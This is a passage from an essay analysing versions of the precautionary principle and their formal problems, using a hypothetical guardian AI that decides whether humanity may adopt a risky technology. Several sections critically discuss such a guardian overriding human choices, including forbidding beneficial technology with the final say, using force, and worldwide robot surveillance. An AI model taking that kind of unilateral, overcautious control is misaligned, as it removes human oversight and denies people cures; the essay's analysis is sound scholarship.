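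Waiting for proof can also cause harm. The European Environment Agency says late action on known hazards has led to millions of deaths. Its *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two volumes on the subject. All 14 case studies in the first volume, from 2001, were cases such as asbestos, in which people gave early warnings and nobody took preventive action. According to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*, governments in some of these cases ignored even "loud and late" warnings. Only five of the 34 case studies in the second volume describe precautionary action.

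These histories show that ignoring warnings can be disastrous, but not how often warnings turn out to be right. The agency mostly chose hazards that had proved real. To judge how much good precaution does, we would also need to know about the early warnings that came to nothing, including those that nobody remembers. Hansen and Tickner say that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers, but comparing their four cases with a selection of famous disasters cannot establish a rate.

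The strong rule doesn't include any comparison of risks. Sunstein points out that the substitutes for asbestos carry risks too, so the rule counts against an asbestos ban. Most people would say the obvious step is to compare those risks with the risks of asbestos itself.

### Attempts to repair the rule

Defenders have several ways to show that the precautionary principle can still guide decisions. Sandin and colleagues consider critics' objection that the principle would ban a food coloring with a one in 10 quintillion chance of causing cancer over a 70-year life, and would ban every other act too, since even taking a day off might somehow start a world war. They answer that this misreads the principle, because no authoritative version they could find requires precautions without any evidence of danger.

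One suggestion is to add a threshold to the rule. The rule could require a stated degree of evidence, such as "strong scientific evidence", or exclude any danger whose probability is below a cutoff. Lawyers and regulators call the second approach *de minimis*, from a legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles. Applying a cutoff requires knowing only whether the probability is above or below it, which is much less information than calculating expected value requires.

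A threshold answers the objection for the food coloring and the day off, but not for Sunstein's examples. He already assumes one, and the dangers of delayed medicines and coal smoke would pass almost any threshold. Both options in the running case would too, since a 2% chance of extinction is a serious risk.

A stricter standard of evidence can break the tie, but not always in the direction that supporters of precaution would like. Scientists know much more about deaths from air pollution than about the chance of a reactor accident, so a rule that recognized only well-established dangers might forbid Germany to close its reactors while permitting it to run them. In general, such a standard gives more weight to familiar dangers than to the new ones the principle was meant to address. It therefore restores guidance only by weakening the strong rule, and the stricter the standard, the more early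 warnings the rule will miss.

Critics object that precaution moves risk elsewhere. Sandin and colleagues reply that this problem results from looking at a decision too narrowly. Suppose a poor country bans a pesticide to protect the environment, its crops fail, and people starve. Someone who maximized expected value but considered only the environment would make the same mistake. Sandin and colleagues propose taking a wider view and applying the precautionary principle to the precautions themselves.

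The comparison with expected value is fair up to a point, since any rule works badly when important consequences are left out. But when famine is included, an expected-value calculation still ranks the options, although the ranking may change, while the strong rule forbids both the pesticide and the ban, which is the paralysis that Sunstein described. Applying the strong rule to itself helps only if "apply" means something milder, such as checking that a precaution does not do more harm than it prevents. That is sensible, but it is a weaker rule that depends mostly on comparing harms. Daniel Steel's template, described earlier, is a more careful version of the same idea, but it also gives up the strong rule's demand that proponents prove an activity safe.

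In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs (2011) defends the strong version as a shift in the burden of proof and denies that it requires eliminating all risk. For example, he proposes a licensing system for chemicals in the United States, under which manufacturers would have to show that their products do not pose significant risks. This would give guidance, because the licensing office would approve or reject each chemical based on the evidence.

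The word "significant" makes the rule a little weaker, but the system avoids paralysis mainly because manufacturers have to show that their chemicals are safe, while the office does not have to show that its refusals are. This one-sided burden of proof may be tolerable when a legislature can overturn the office's decisions once the harm from refusal becomes obvious, but it is harder to defend in a guardian AI with the final say. In the running case, such a guardian would forbid the technology without considering the cures that people would lose.

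Sunstein himself sees value in the principle and suggests refashioning it so that officials pay careful attention to unlikely catastrophes and weigh the risks on each side. The next section discusses his narrower principles for catastrophic risks. Narrowing the rule this way would change the result in the running case. If only extinction counted as harm, the guardian would ignore the lost cures and compare only a 2% chance of extinction with a 3% chance.

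## Precaution limited to catastrophe

The strong rule forbids nearly every option, because nearly every option does some harm, so several authors have limited precaution to harms that are catastrophic or irreversible. Such a rule leaves the choice between two limits for arsenic in drinking water to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because neither limit could cause a catastrophe. The authors disagree about what other conditions must hold before precaution applies, and most of the difficulties lie in those conditions.

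### Gardiner's core principle

In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner built a "core" precautionary principle on maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024) quotes Gardiner's starting example in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*. One option brings either $100 or a bullet, the other either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If nobody knows how likely these outcomes are, maximin recommends the $50 option, and it is hard to disagree. If there were good evidence that the bullet was extremely unlikely, the $100 option might be better.

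Gardiner took his conditions for using maximin from John Rawls, who had relied on them in his theory of justice:

1. The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The chooser cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The rejected options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Gardiner adds that the outcomes must be realistic. He thinks climate change qualifies because the climate is too complex for anyone to predict the size and timing of the damage, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilizing emissions.

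Critics complain that these conditions make the decision too easy. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, points out that several rules that usually conflict with maximin agree with it here, so the core gives little guidance on which rule to follow in harder decisions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) questions whether the principle captures even the easy cases well, and argues that a handful of practices from navigation better match people's intuitions about precaution. An easy rule would still be useful to a guardian AI if the conditions often held, but they don't hold in the running case.

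### When extinction is possible either way

The worst possible outcome is extinction whether the guardian forbids or permits the technology. Maximin ignores the difference between 2% and 3%, so it ranks the options as equal.

This problem is common. In *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, Phillips-Robins (2022) imagines an official who faces a possible pandemic and looks for the policy that rules out the worst case. No such policy exists, so maximin gives the official no guidance. Steel's summary of Gardiner's principle would exclude both examples, because it requires the precaution to ensure that people avoid the catastrophe. A ban that leaves a 2% chance of extinction does not ensure this.

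Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks the tie without probabilities by comparing the next-worst outcomes. These are survival in a world worth 1 under the ban and survival in a world worth 2 under permission. Leximin therefore permits the technology, which is probably not what people who favor maximin intend.

To justify a ban, the guardian has to compare how likely extinction is under each option. It doesn't need exact figures, because it can know that a technology adds a danger and removes none without knowing whether the background risk is 2% or 20%. But many technologies add some dangers and reduce others. A laboratory method that helps people design vaccines may also help them design viruses, and then the guardian must estimate which effect is larger. A rule that always chose the lower chance of extinction would also forbid a technology that added a one-in-a-trillion risk, however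 many lives it saved.

The usual remedy, as with the strong rule, is to ignore far-fetched dangers. Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes does this, and the philosopher Jeroen Hopster lists similar demands, including Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". Phillips-Robins objects that nobody can sensibly set such a threshold without numbers. A 0.01% risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable even if a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. He argues that once officials have the numbers, they might as well use them in a cost-benefit analysis. This goes a little too far, because a cutoff requires less information than an expected value. But no plausible cutoff would help in the running case.

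### Cures, costs and "miracles"

The condition about gains is harder to meet. Suppose the technology's benefits include cures for fatal diseases. Someone dying of one of those diseases does not care "very little" about living. If the cures would have saved a million people a year, a ban would lead to 100 million deaths over the century while preventing 80 million expected deaths from extinction. (These figures are illustrative, like the running case, and leave out future generations.) The ban also has an outcome that the patients can hardly accept.

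Rawls's chooser cares little about the extra gains in themselves, as someone with enough money might not care about another $50. A defender might instead say that these losses are small compared with extinction. Gardiner's treatment of climate change suggests this reply, since he calls the costs of cutting emissions manageable, especially in relation to the possible damage. But almost any gain is small compared with the end of humanity, so the condition would no longer limit the rule. Gardiner's principle therefore does not cover a technology that cures fatal diseases, unless the guardian could get the cures some other way.

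Sunstein makes a similar objection about climate policy and artificial intelligence. If countries did everything they could to eliminate the worst case for the climate, energy prices would rise steeply and many people would become poorer or lose their jobs. Eliminating the worst cases of artificial intelligence would mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. He warns regulators not to ignore the best cases, since these may bring "miracles".

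Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without knowing the probabilities. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or, at worst, a net loss of $10 million. Maximin requires banning it, but a country that can easily absorb a $10 million loss should probably ignore maximin. If the loss were a matter of life and death, maximin would be more attractive. When two options have about equally bad worst cases but one has a far better best case, Sunstein would choose that one.

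Read literally, that advice permits the technology in the running case, because the worst case is the same either way and the best case is twice as good if the technology is permitted. It also treats a 2% and a 3% chance of extinction as equivalent. A guardian that thought the extra percentage point mattered would have to reintroduce likelihoods, as it would under maximin.

Sunstein also describes a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser disasters, some of them 90% likely. If it follows maximin, it may spend everything on the first few catastrophes and have nothing left for disasters that are almost sure to happen. He still concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn more. If people end up taking too many precautions, he writes,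 "so be it". Excess precautions are easier to accept when they cost money than when they keep someone from getting a cure.

### Can probabilities really be missing?

Gardiner's principle also applies only when reliable probabilities are unavailable, and Phillips-Robins thinks policy makers never face that situation. He follows the economist Milton Friedman, who argued that people act as if they had a probability for every event. Someone invited to a restaurant during an epidemic must go or stay home, and either choice reveals a rough estimate of the danger. A government that does nothing about a threat is also acting on such an estimate. Phillips-Robins thinks policy makers with bad estimates should improve them.

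Sunstein replies that a choice can reveal a probability without giving anyone a good reason to act on it. He imagines an urn of 250 balls, some blue and some green, in unknown proportions. A player may draw a ball, winning $1,000 if it is blue and losing $1,000 if it is green. An observer could infer something about the player's beliefs from whether she draws, but would learn nothing about the urn. Sunstein accepts that complete uncertainty is rare. More often, officials can place a risk within a range, such as 1% to 5%, but cannot say where in that range it lies.

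Such a range is sometimes enough to make a decision. Under the breakeven analysis that Sunstein recommends, officials should adopt a regulation that costs $100 million if its benefits lie anywhere between $150 million and $5 billion. The same method works on the running case, where the breakeven chance of survival with the technology is 49%. A guardian that knew only that the chance was between 60% and 97% could still rank the options if it maximized expected value.

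The dispute also affects a standard objection to maximin, that it makes sense only for someone with infinite aversion to risk. Phillips-Robins gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives, but that maximin rules out because it has a 0.001% chance of a serious hidden defect. Sunstein replies that the objection depends on probabilities, so it fails when there are none. He grants that it has force when officials know that every probability in the range is small.

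Advanced AI is one of the better candidates for deep uncertainty. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that analysts have not anticipated many of its possible catastrophes, so they cannot list all the events that need probabilities. It proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically. A guardian AI could always produce a probability estimate, but it would also have to judge for itself whether the estimate was reliable. If it applied Gardiner's principle, it could switch from expected value to maximin just by deciding not to trust its estimates.

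### Paying for options and weighting the worst case

*Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006), an earlier attempt to repair the precautionary principle, proposes two narrower principles that don't use maximin in its pure form. The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle applies when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood. Regulators should then pay for an "option", the ability to prevent the harm later, once they know more. The "Off Switch" for frontier AI described earlier is such an option.

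Keeping an option open has limited value, which can be estimated by letting the guardian in the running case wait. Suppose the technology has about a 1% chance of being certain to kill everyone and is otherwise harmless, which gives the same 97% chance of survival as before, and that a study would reveal which it is. Banning the technology only if the study found it lethal would raise the expected value from 1.94 to 1.95. But if the benefits arrive evenly over the century, each year of waiting lowers the expected value by about 0.01. On these illustrative numbers, a guardian that maximized expected value should wait at most about a year for the study. It should not wait at all if the only way to learn about the danger is to release the technology.

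The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle calls for special precautions against worst-case scenarios. It gives catastrophes extra weight without letting them override everything else, which avoids the main problems of maximin. However, the decision then depends on how large that weight is. In the running case, the multiplier has to exceed 49 to change the decision, so doubling the importance of the extra percentage point of risk would make no difference. A later section examines the effects of building the extra weight into the AI's objective.

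### Steel's proportionality

Steel's template, described earlier, keeps the precautionary principle general but limits what it can justify. Its two checks are consistency (the rule must not recommend against its own precaution) and efficiency (cheaper precautions come first), and together they make up what he means by proportionality. If no version of the principle could consistently recommend a preemptive war, for example, nobody could use the principle to justify that war. (Steel and Martin Peterson disagree about whether a rule of this kind can be coherent, which the next section takes up.)

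Whether a ban passes Steel's tests in the running case depends on which harms the guardian counts. If its rule is to ban any activity that some scientific evidence links to human extinction, the ban is consistent as long as it does not itself make extinction more likely. It is also efficient, because the case offers no precaution with fewer drawbacks. But if the rule covers anything that could cause mass death, and the ban would deprive millions of people of cures, the ban fails the consistency test because the same rule recommends against it. Steel's tests prevent the guardian from contradicting itself, but they don't determine which harms it should count.

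### The ruin argument

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends the most demanding of the catastrophe-only rules. The rule applies to "ruin", a loss from which the whole system cannot recover, as when a gambler loses everything or a species goes extinct. If an action has a suspected risk of global ruin, its proponents must show with near-certainty that it is safe, however large its benefits.

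The rule does not cover local harms, however serious. Crossing the road can kill a pedestrian, but the harm does not spread to everyone else. Taleb and colleagues also leave vaccines and small amounts of nuclear power to ordinary risk management. They apply the rule to genetically modified crops, because the crops can crossbreed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control.

Their main argument is that small risks of ruin accumulate when repeated. If a small risk looks reasonable once, it looks equally reasonable the next time. If each exposure carries an independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows. The table gives illustrative values.

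| Risk each time | Survival after 10 exposures | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Small risks of ruin accumulate, which is a strong argument against judging each technology in isolation. A guardian that approved 100 technologies, each with a 1% chance of ending humanity, would probably end it. But Taleb and colleagues go further and say people must treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable. That follows only if the risks keep coming and do not shrink fast enough. If the first risk were 1% and each later one were half the one before, the chance of surviving all of them would be about 98%, even if the series never ended.

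The repetition argument also applies to a ban. If every century offered the same choice as the running case, humanity's chance of surviving 100 centuries would be about 5% under a guardian that always permitted the technology and about 13% under one that always forbade it. The ban does better, but it also leads to ruin in the end. To survive in the long run, humanity would have to reduce the 2% background risk, and some of the technologies a guardian might block could help.

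Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin is infinitely harmful. They measure harm by adding up destruction over the time it lasts, and extinction lasts forever, so even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite gain. In the running case, this argument cannot favor the lower risk, because a 2% chance of infinite harm is as bad as a 3% chance. It is also unclear why the gains must be finite, since a permanent cure for a disease would help people for as long as there were people. Phillips-Robins adds that individuals accept some risk of death for other things they value, which they could not sensibly do if death were infinitely bad.

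In practice, the rule still forbids the technology, because Taleb and colleagues apply it to new actions and regard obstructing them as legitimate. The earlier reply to the strong rule applies here too. As Steel argues, a ban is also an action, and it plainly is one when a guardian AI stops people by force. Taleb and colleagues do warn against adding new interventions to prevent a harm, because these are likely to have unforeseen effects, and they prefer to remove the cause of the danger. Goertzel's Nanny, with its worldwide surveillance and army of robots, looks like the kind of intervention they mean.

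Their treatment of modified crops shows how much depends on deciding that a risk is global. They call the appeal to famine as a reason for growing the crops "deceitful", compare it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty, and argue that better farm policy could feed people without the crops. Sunstein thinks that modified food could be an inexpensive source of nutrition for very poor people, and that the crops now look "badly out of date" as an example of when to use maximin. If he is right, a guardian that had accepted their argument in 2014 would have kept that food from very poor people because it had misclassified the danger.

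### Maximin in AI regulation

Legal scholars have begun to apply these ideas to AI. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) responds to an argument in the newsletter *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the risk of extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He accepts that this is a best guess, but thinks that uncertainty combined with a serious chance of catastrophe calls for maximin. As a small first step, he endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The governor vetoed it later the same month.

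Tokson also argues that people can estimate the risk by breaking it into parts, such as the chance that someone builds an extremely capable AI and the chance that its goals conflict with human interests, and multiplying the results. This is a reasonable answer to *AI Snake Oil*, but it weakens the case for maximin, since the better the estimates, the less reason there is to use a rule that ignores them. He also concedes that regulation might be unjustified if its harm to innovation probably outweighed the harms it prevented, an exception that maximin does not allow.

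Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, rely on the precautionary principle without tying it to maximin. They argue that it is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI even though scientists disagree about the probability. Like the weak version, this obligation would not specify how much a government must do, since a reporting requirement and a worldwide ban could both count as reducing the risk.

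The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, takes a very different approach in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, which favors rules for particular uses of AI and redress for harm after it occurs. That could work well for a faulty medical program, but not for extinction, which nobody could redress. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock expect AI to be even harder to regulate than earlier technologies, and think markets handle its most serious risks poorly.

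Few of the measures under discussion would rule out the worst case, which is a problem for the maximin argument. SB 1047 would have left extinction possible, so maximin gives no reason to prefer the bill to no bill. The bill's supporters had to believe that it would reduce the chance of a catastrophe enough to justify its burdens.

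## Proofs that precautionary rules are inconsistent

If extinction is possible whether or not a guardian AI forbids a technology, the guardian has to compare how likely extinction is under each option. In 2006, the philosopher Martin Peterson identified a problem with rules based on that comparison. Sunstein had objected informally that the strong rule forbids every option. Peterson stated several precautionary rules precisely and proved that each conflicts with other conditions he thinks a good decision rule should meet. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, he took this to show that "no version of the precautionary principle can be reasonably applied" to decisions that may have fatal outcomes. That conclusion is stronger than the proofs support, because a defender can reject one of the other conditions, although rejecting any of them has drawbacks.

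### Peterson's two theorems

Peterson calls an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to warrant precaution, and he leaves the exact cutoff open. His proofs use only a ranking of outcomes by likelihood, but the rules are easier to follow with numbers, so let *p*(A) be the chance that act A has a fatal outcome.

- The strict rule, which Peterson labels PP(α), prefers A to B whenever *p*(A) < *p*(B). If *p*(A) = *p*(B), it ranks the two acts as equally good.
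- The tolerant rule, PP(δ), ignores small differences. It prefers A to B if *p*(B) exceeds *p*(A) by a sufficient amount, as long as the fatal outcomes are equally bad and neither is negligibly unlikely.

Peterson formalized two more versions, but both imply the tolerant rule, which he considered too weak for any advocate of precaution to reject. His proofs also use four general conditions on rational choice:

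- Dominance: if one act turns out at least as well as another in every possible state of the world, nobody should prefer the other.
- Total ordering: the chooser can compare any two acts, and her preferences are transitive, so if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
- Covariance: other things being equal, the less likely a bad outcome is, the better.
- The Archimedean condition: a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes can exactly make up for some non-negligible change in the chance of a fatal one.

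The first theorem is that the strict rule is inconsistent with dominance, total ordering and covariance. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) gives a shorter proof that needs only covariance. The proof compares two acts with the same total risk, as in this example.

| Act | 97% chance | 2% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No disaster | Half of humanity dies | Everyone dies |
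| B | No disaster | Everyone dies | Half of humanity dies |

Each act has a 3% chance of a fatal outcome, so the strict rule ranks them as equally good. But B is twice as likely as A to kill everyone, so covariance requires preferring A.

A defender can avoid the inconsistency by dropping the clause about ties. The clause is strange anyway, because if the technology in the running case added no risk, the strict rule would rank a world worth 2 as no better than a world worth 1. Stewart grants that advocates of precaution may not want this clause.

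The second theorem, whose conclusion is harder to avoid, shows that the tolerant rule is inconsistent with dominance, total ordering and the Archimedean condition. A gamble with four equally likely outcomes, +10, +5, −5 and −10, where −10 is fatal, illustrates the Archimedean condition. Moving ten percentage points of probability from +10 to +5 makes the gamble worse, and moving ten points from −10 to −5 exactly offsets the loss.

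Suppose a guardian follows the tolerant rule and counts any difference in extinction risk of more than half a percentage point as sufficient. In the running case, permitting the technology raises the chance of extinction from 2% to 3%, so the guardian prefers the ban, however good the world with the technology would be. But if the guardian also accepts trade-offs of this size, some benefit must exactly offset the extra percentage point of risk. If it maximized expected value, for example, a world worth about 1.01 instead of 1 would be enough. With that benefit, the two options would be equally good, but the tolerant rule would still rank the ban higher.

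The Archimedean condition directly guarantees only some non-negligible trade-off, which might fall within the tolerance. But transitivity allows a chain of small trade-offs to add up to a large one, as a worked example below shows.

### Boyer-Kassem's objections and Peterson's replies

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, Boyer-Kassem (2017) accepts that the proofs are valid but rejects some of their premises. He also points out that "incoherent" is misleading, because the proofs show that the principle conflicts with other conditions, not that it contradicts itself.

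He objects that the proofs require a list of possible outcomes, although precaution may matter most when nobody can make one. For example, the damage that chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer came as a surprise. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, replies that his theorem assumes only that a ranking of the outcomes exists, not that the decision maker knows it. Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, accepts this for likelihoods but not for values, since some outcomes may remain impossible to compare however much people learn.

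Appealing to unknown outcomes does little to help a guardian AI avoid the theorem. A guardian that applied the tolerant rule would already be comparing likelihoods, and it could not apply the rule to a danger it had never thought of. Stefánsson adds that nobody has yet formulated a plausible and precise decision rule, precautionary or otherwise, for people who know they are unaware of some outcomes.

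Another objection concerns acts with several possible fatal outcomes. Suppose a nuclear plant is leaking, and a repair team can use one of two methods. With method X, any of eight different accidents could kill the team, each with a 1% chance. With method Y, only one accident could, with a 3% chance. Y is safer, because the total chance of death is 3% rather than 8%. But in Peterson's formal version, the tolerant rule compares acts only by their most likely fatal outcome, so it ranks X (1%) above Y (3%). Describing the eight accidents as a single accident with an 8% chance reverses the ranking.

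Peterson answers that standard decision theory can also give different advice when people describe a problem differently, and that the merged description is better. Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson doesn't say why. Stefánsson gives a better answer by applying the tolerant rule only to decisions with one fatal outcome per act. A general principle that implies a bad rule for these simple decisions is itself bad. This argument also applies to a guardian that takes precautions only against extinction.

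The most serious objection is to the Archimedean condition. The idea behind precaution is that some outcomes are so bad that no benefit can make up for the risk of them, whereas under the Archimedean condition, some benefit can. Boyer-Kassem is therefore not surprised that the two conflict. He also doubts that people can always compare different kinds of value, such as money and human lives. Peterson concedes that the intuition behind the condition conflicts with the precautionary principle, but suggests that somebody could prove a similar theorem for values that people cannot compare.

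Boyer-Kassem concludes that the theorem is no argument against people who accept precaution, because they never accepted the Archimedean condition. He thinks it only shows where precaution departs from cost-benefit analysis. That is fair, but rejecting the condition is awkward for the many defenders who want to allow some trade-offs. Steel, for instance, observes that defenders often dismiss absolutist readings of the principle as unfair distortions.

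Steel's narrower objection would let a defender accept trade-offs and still reject the condition. He imagines an official who can only sort outcomes into broad categories, such as "excellent" and "catastrophic", and evidence into categories such as "strong" and "minimal". Steel thinks the official could only give an arbitrary answer about how much more credible a catastrophe would have to become to offset *precisely* a better chance of an excellent outcome, because the official has no measure of either quantity.

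### A cycle of six technologies

Stefánsson avoids Steel's objection by removing the word "precisely". His weak Archimedean condition says that better chances of ordinary goods can *at least* make up for some non-negligible increase in the chance of a catastrophe. For example, he says, most people happily support AI research despite warnings of existential risk, because of benefits such as fewer traffic deaths and more accurate medical diagnoses.

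The weak condition also holds for many values that are hard to compare. Perhaps no amount of pleasure is exactly as good as a given amount of freedom, but a life with much pleasure and little freedom may still be better than one with hardly any pleasure and slightly more freedom.

Stefánsson proves that no decision rule can satisfy the tolerant rule, the weak Archimedean condition and transitivity together. He doesn't assume dominance, but he does assume that unless a catastrophe is already almost certain, its probability can rise by enough to trigger the rule.

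His proof uses a chain of small trade-offs. Suppose a guardian ignores differences in extinction risk of up to 0.5 percentage points and decides such cases by their benefits. Six technologies come up for approval, one after another. Each adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction and 0.1 to the value of the world if humanity survives. The starting figures come from the ban in the running case, and the others are illustrative.

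| Technologies permitted | Chance of extinction | Worth of the world if humanity survives | Better than the row above? | Better than permitting none? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 1.0 | | |
| One | 2.1% | 1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Two | 2.2% | 1.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Three | 2.3% | 1.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Four | 2.4% | 1.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Five | 2.5% | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Six | 2.6% | 1.6 | Yes | No |

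Each technology adds less risk than the tolerance, so the guardian accepts each one for its benefits. Let A₀ mean permitting none of them, A₁ permitting one, and so on, and let ≺ mean "is worse than". Then A₀ ≺ A₁ ≺ … ≺ A₆, and transitivity implies that A₆ is better than A₀. But A₆ carries 0.6 percentage points more risk than A₀, which exceeds the tolerance, so the tolerant rule ranks A₀ above A₆, making the guardian's preferences cyclic.

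If the guardian could withdraw its approvals, it might permit all six technologies, withdraw every approval, and start again. Anyone who could charge it a small fee for each change could do so indefinitely, which decision theorists call a money pump. If it could not withdraw them, it would end up in a situation it ranked below its starting point.

A guardian with the same tolerance would forbid the technology in the running case, which adds a percentage point of risk. But ten technologies like those in the table would together have the same effect, raising the chance of extinction to 3% and the worth of the world to 2. A developer could therefore get the forbidden technology approved by splitting it into ten parts and submitting them one at a time, if the guardian compared each part only with the situation at that moment.

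### When the parts pass and the whole fails

A guardian could avoid the cycle by limiting the total risk instead of the differences in risk between options. Stefánsson considers a threshold rule, under which B is preferable to A if A's chance of catastrophe is above a fixed limit and B's is not. This rule is compatible with transitivity, but it causes problems when a decision has several parts.

The precautionary rule conflicts with a principle that Stefánsson calls "sub-alternative dominance", under which an option that is at least as good as another in every part should be at least as good overall. For instance, someone who would rather live in Boston than Miami in every season should prefer living in Boston overall. Stefánsson applies the principle only when the parts do not affect each other. Drinking is an exception because its effects can build up, so a person might reasonably want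 a few drinks on any given evening but not want to drink every evening.

Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the guardian considers biotechnology and nanotechnology separately. In each field, current practice carries a 0.4% chance of catastrophe, and an expansion would carry a 0.6% chance but bring large benefits. Both figures are below the limit, so the guardian prefers the expansion in each field. But expanding both carries a risk of about 1.2%, compared with about 0.8% for current practice in both. Under the threshold rule, the guardian therefore prefers current practice when it considers the fields together, despite preferring expansion in each. This happens even if the fields do not interact, because their risks add up.

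The result means that a regulator who rules on farm chemicals one at a time could find each chemical acceptable but the whole set unacceptable. Stefánsson argues that to avoid this, she would have to evaluate all at once every chemical that anyone might ever submit, which he calls infeasible. He proves that the tolerant rule has this problem as well as the cycle.

Stefánsson (2024) notes in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that many decision rules, not just precautionary ones, go wrong when individually trivial harms add up to something serious. Boyer-Kassem (2019) challenges the scope of the proofs in *Comment* using judgment aggregation theory, which studies how groups can combine their members' opinions consistently.

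The conflict with sub-alternative dominance seems much less damaging than the cycle. A family might afford any one of five vacations but not all five, and nobody would call its budget irrational. Stefánsson himself allows that defenders might be able to accept the conflict, and he emphasizes its practical drawbacks.

### Stewart's theorems and his alternative

Stewart extends Peterson's theorems to deep uncertainty and to values that people cannot compare. He asks which options on a menu are acceptable to choose, rather than which option someone prefers. Two options can both be acceptable without being equally good, so the chooser does not have to compare every pair. Stewart assumes only that every menu contains at least one acceptable option. The strict rule, restated in these terms, still conflicts with covariance.

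The tolerant rule conflicts with the very weak condition that, for at least one pair of options, the chooser may accept the one that is sufficiently more likely to end in catastrophe. This result answers Boyer-Kassem's doubt that anyone could extend the theorem, but it leaves very little to prove, because the tolerant rule forbids that choice for every pair. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify a large increase in the risk of extinction will reject the condition. Stefánsson's theorem is more troubling for defenders because it starts from small trade-offs that many of them accept.

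Stewart also discusses a two-step rule, called E + Γ, that reconciles trade-offs with precaution. The guardian works with a set of probability estimates. It first keeps only the options that have the highest expected value on at least one estimate. From these, it picks the option whose lowest expected value across all the estimates is highest. If there is only one estimate, this is the same as maximizing expected value.

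In the running case, suppose the guardian can only place the technology's chance of survival between 60% and 97%. The whole range is above the breakeven point of 49%, so the guardian rules out the ban and permits the technology. If the range extends down to 40%, each option is best on some estimates. Permission could then be worth as little as 0.80, so the guardian chooses the ban, which has an expected value of 0.98.

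Adding a third option can change this otherwise attractive rule's verdict on the first two. Suppose the guardian could instead permit a rival technology, but not both. The rival's expected value is 1.90 if the first technology's chance of survival is 40%, and it falls steadily to 0.50 as that chance rises to 97%. On every estimate, one of the two technologies has a higher expected value than the ban, so the guardian discards the ban. It then permits the first technology, because its lowest expected value is 0.80 and the rival's is 0.50. On these illustrative figures, the guardian permits a technology that it would have forbidden without the rival, even though it rejects the rival. This violates what Stewart calls the central coherence constraint on choice, that an acceptable option should remain acceptable when others are no longer available.

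### What a defender can give up

Few defenders of precaution would give up transitivity. Some philosophers, notably Larry Temkin, have argued against it, but a guardian with circular preferences could undo its own decisions.

A defender could instead reject trade-offs between catastrophic risk and ordinary goods. In *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, Steel and Bartha (2023) develop a "lexical" version of the principle. When the catastrophe is extinction, the guardian picks the option with the lowest probability of it and considers other harms and benefits only to break ties. This version adds a sensible tie-breaker to the strict rule, and it satisfies transitivity.

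The drawback is that a tiny difference in risk outweighs everything else. Stefánsson gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the physics laboratory CERN. Before its test run in 2008, the biochemist Otto Rössler and others warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. CERN's safety review concluded that there was no danger, since nature had already produced such collisions many times. Stefánsson thinks the critics were almost certainly wrong, but that their arguments should have raised the estimated probability of disaster very slightly. If so, the lexical rule would have forbidden the experiment, however much anyone expected to learn from it.

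Ignoring probabilities below some cutoff would help, but if the estimate were just under the cutoff, one more dissenting scientist could push it over and reverse the decision. A vague cutoff avoids this sudden change, but then the rule either allows cycles like the one above or sometimes leaves no permissible option.

Supporters of the lexical model defend it as a good enough approximation when exact probabilities are unavailable. Stefánsson accepts that it may sometimes work better in practice than trying to calculate expected value. Boyer-Kassem has also moved in this direction, proposing with Duchene (2023) a more general lexical model that includes expected utility theory as a special case. Their model also allows for "ethical catastrophes", which might include discrimination, such as blood services turning away men who have sex with men as a precaution against HIV.

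A defender who wants to keep both transitivity and trade-offs can adopt the threshold rule and give up judging technologies one at a time. This looks like the smallest concession, provided someone can track the total risk.

### Could a guardian evaluate everything at once?

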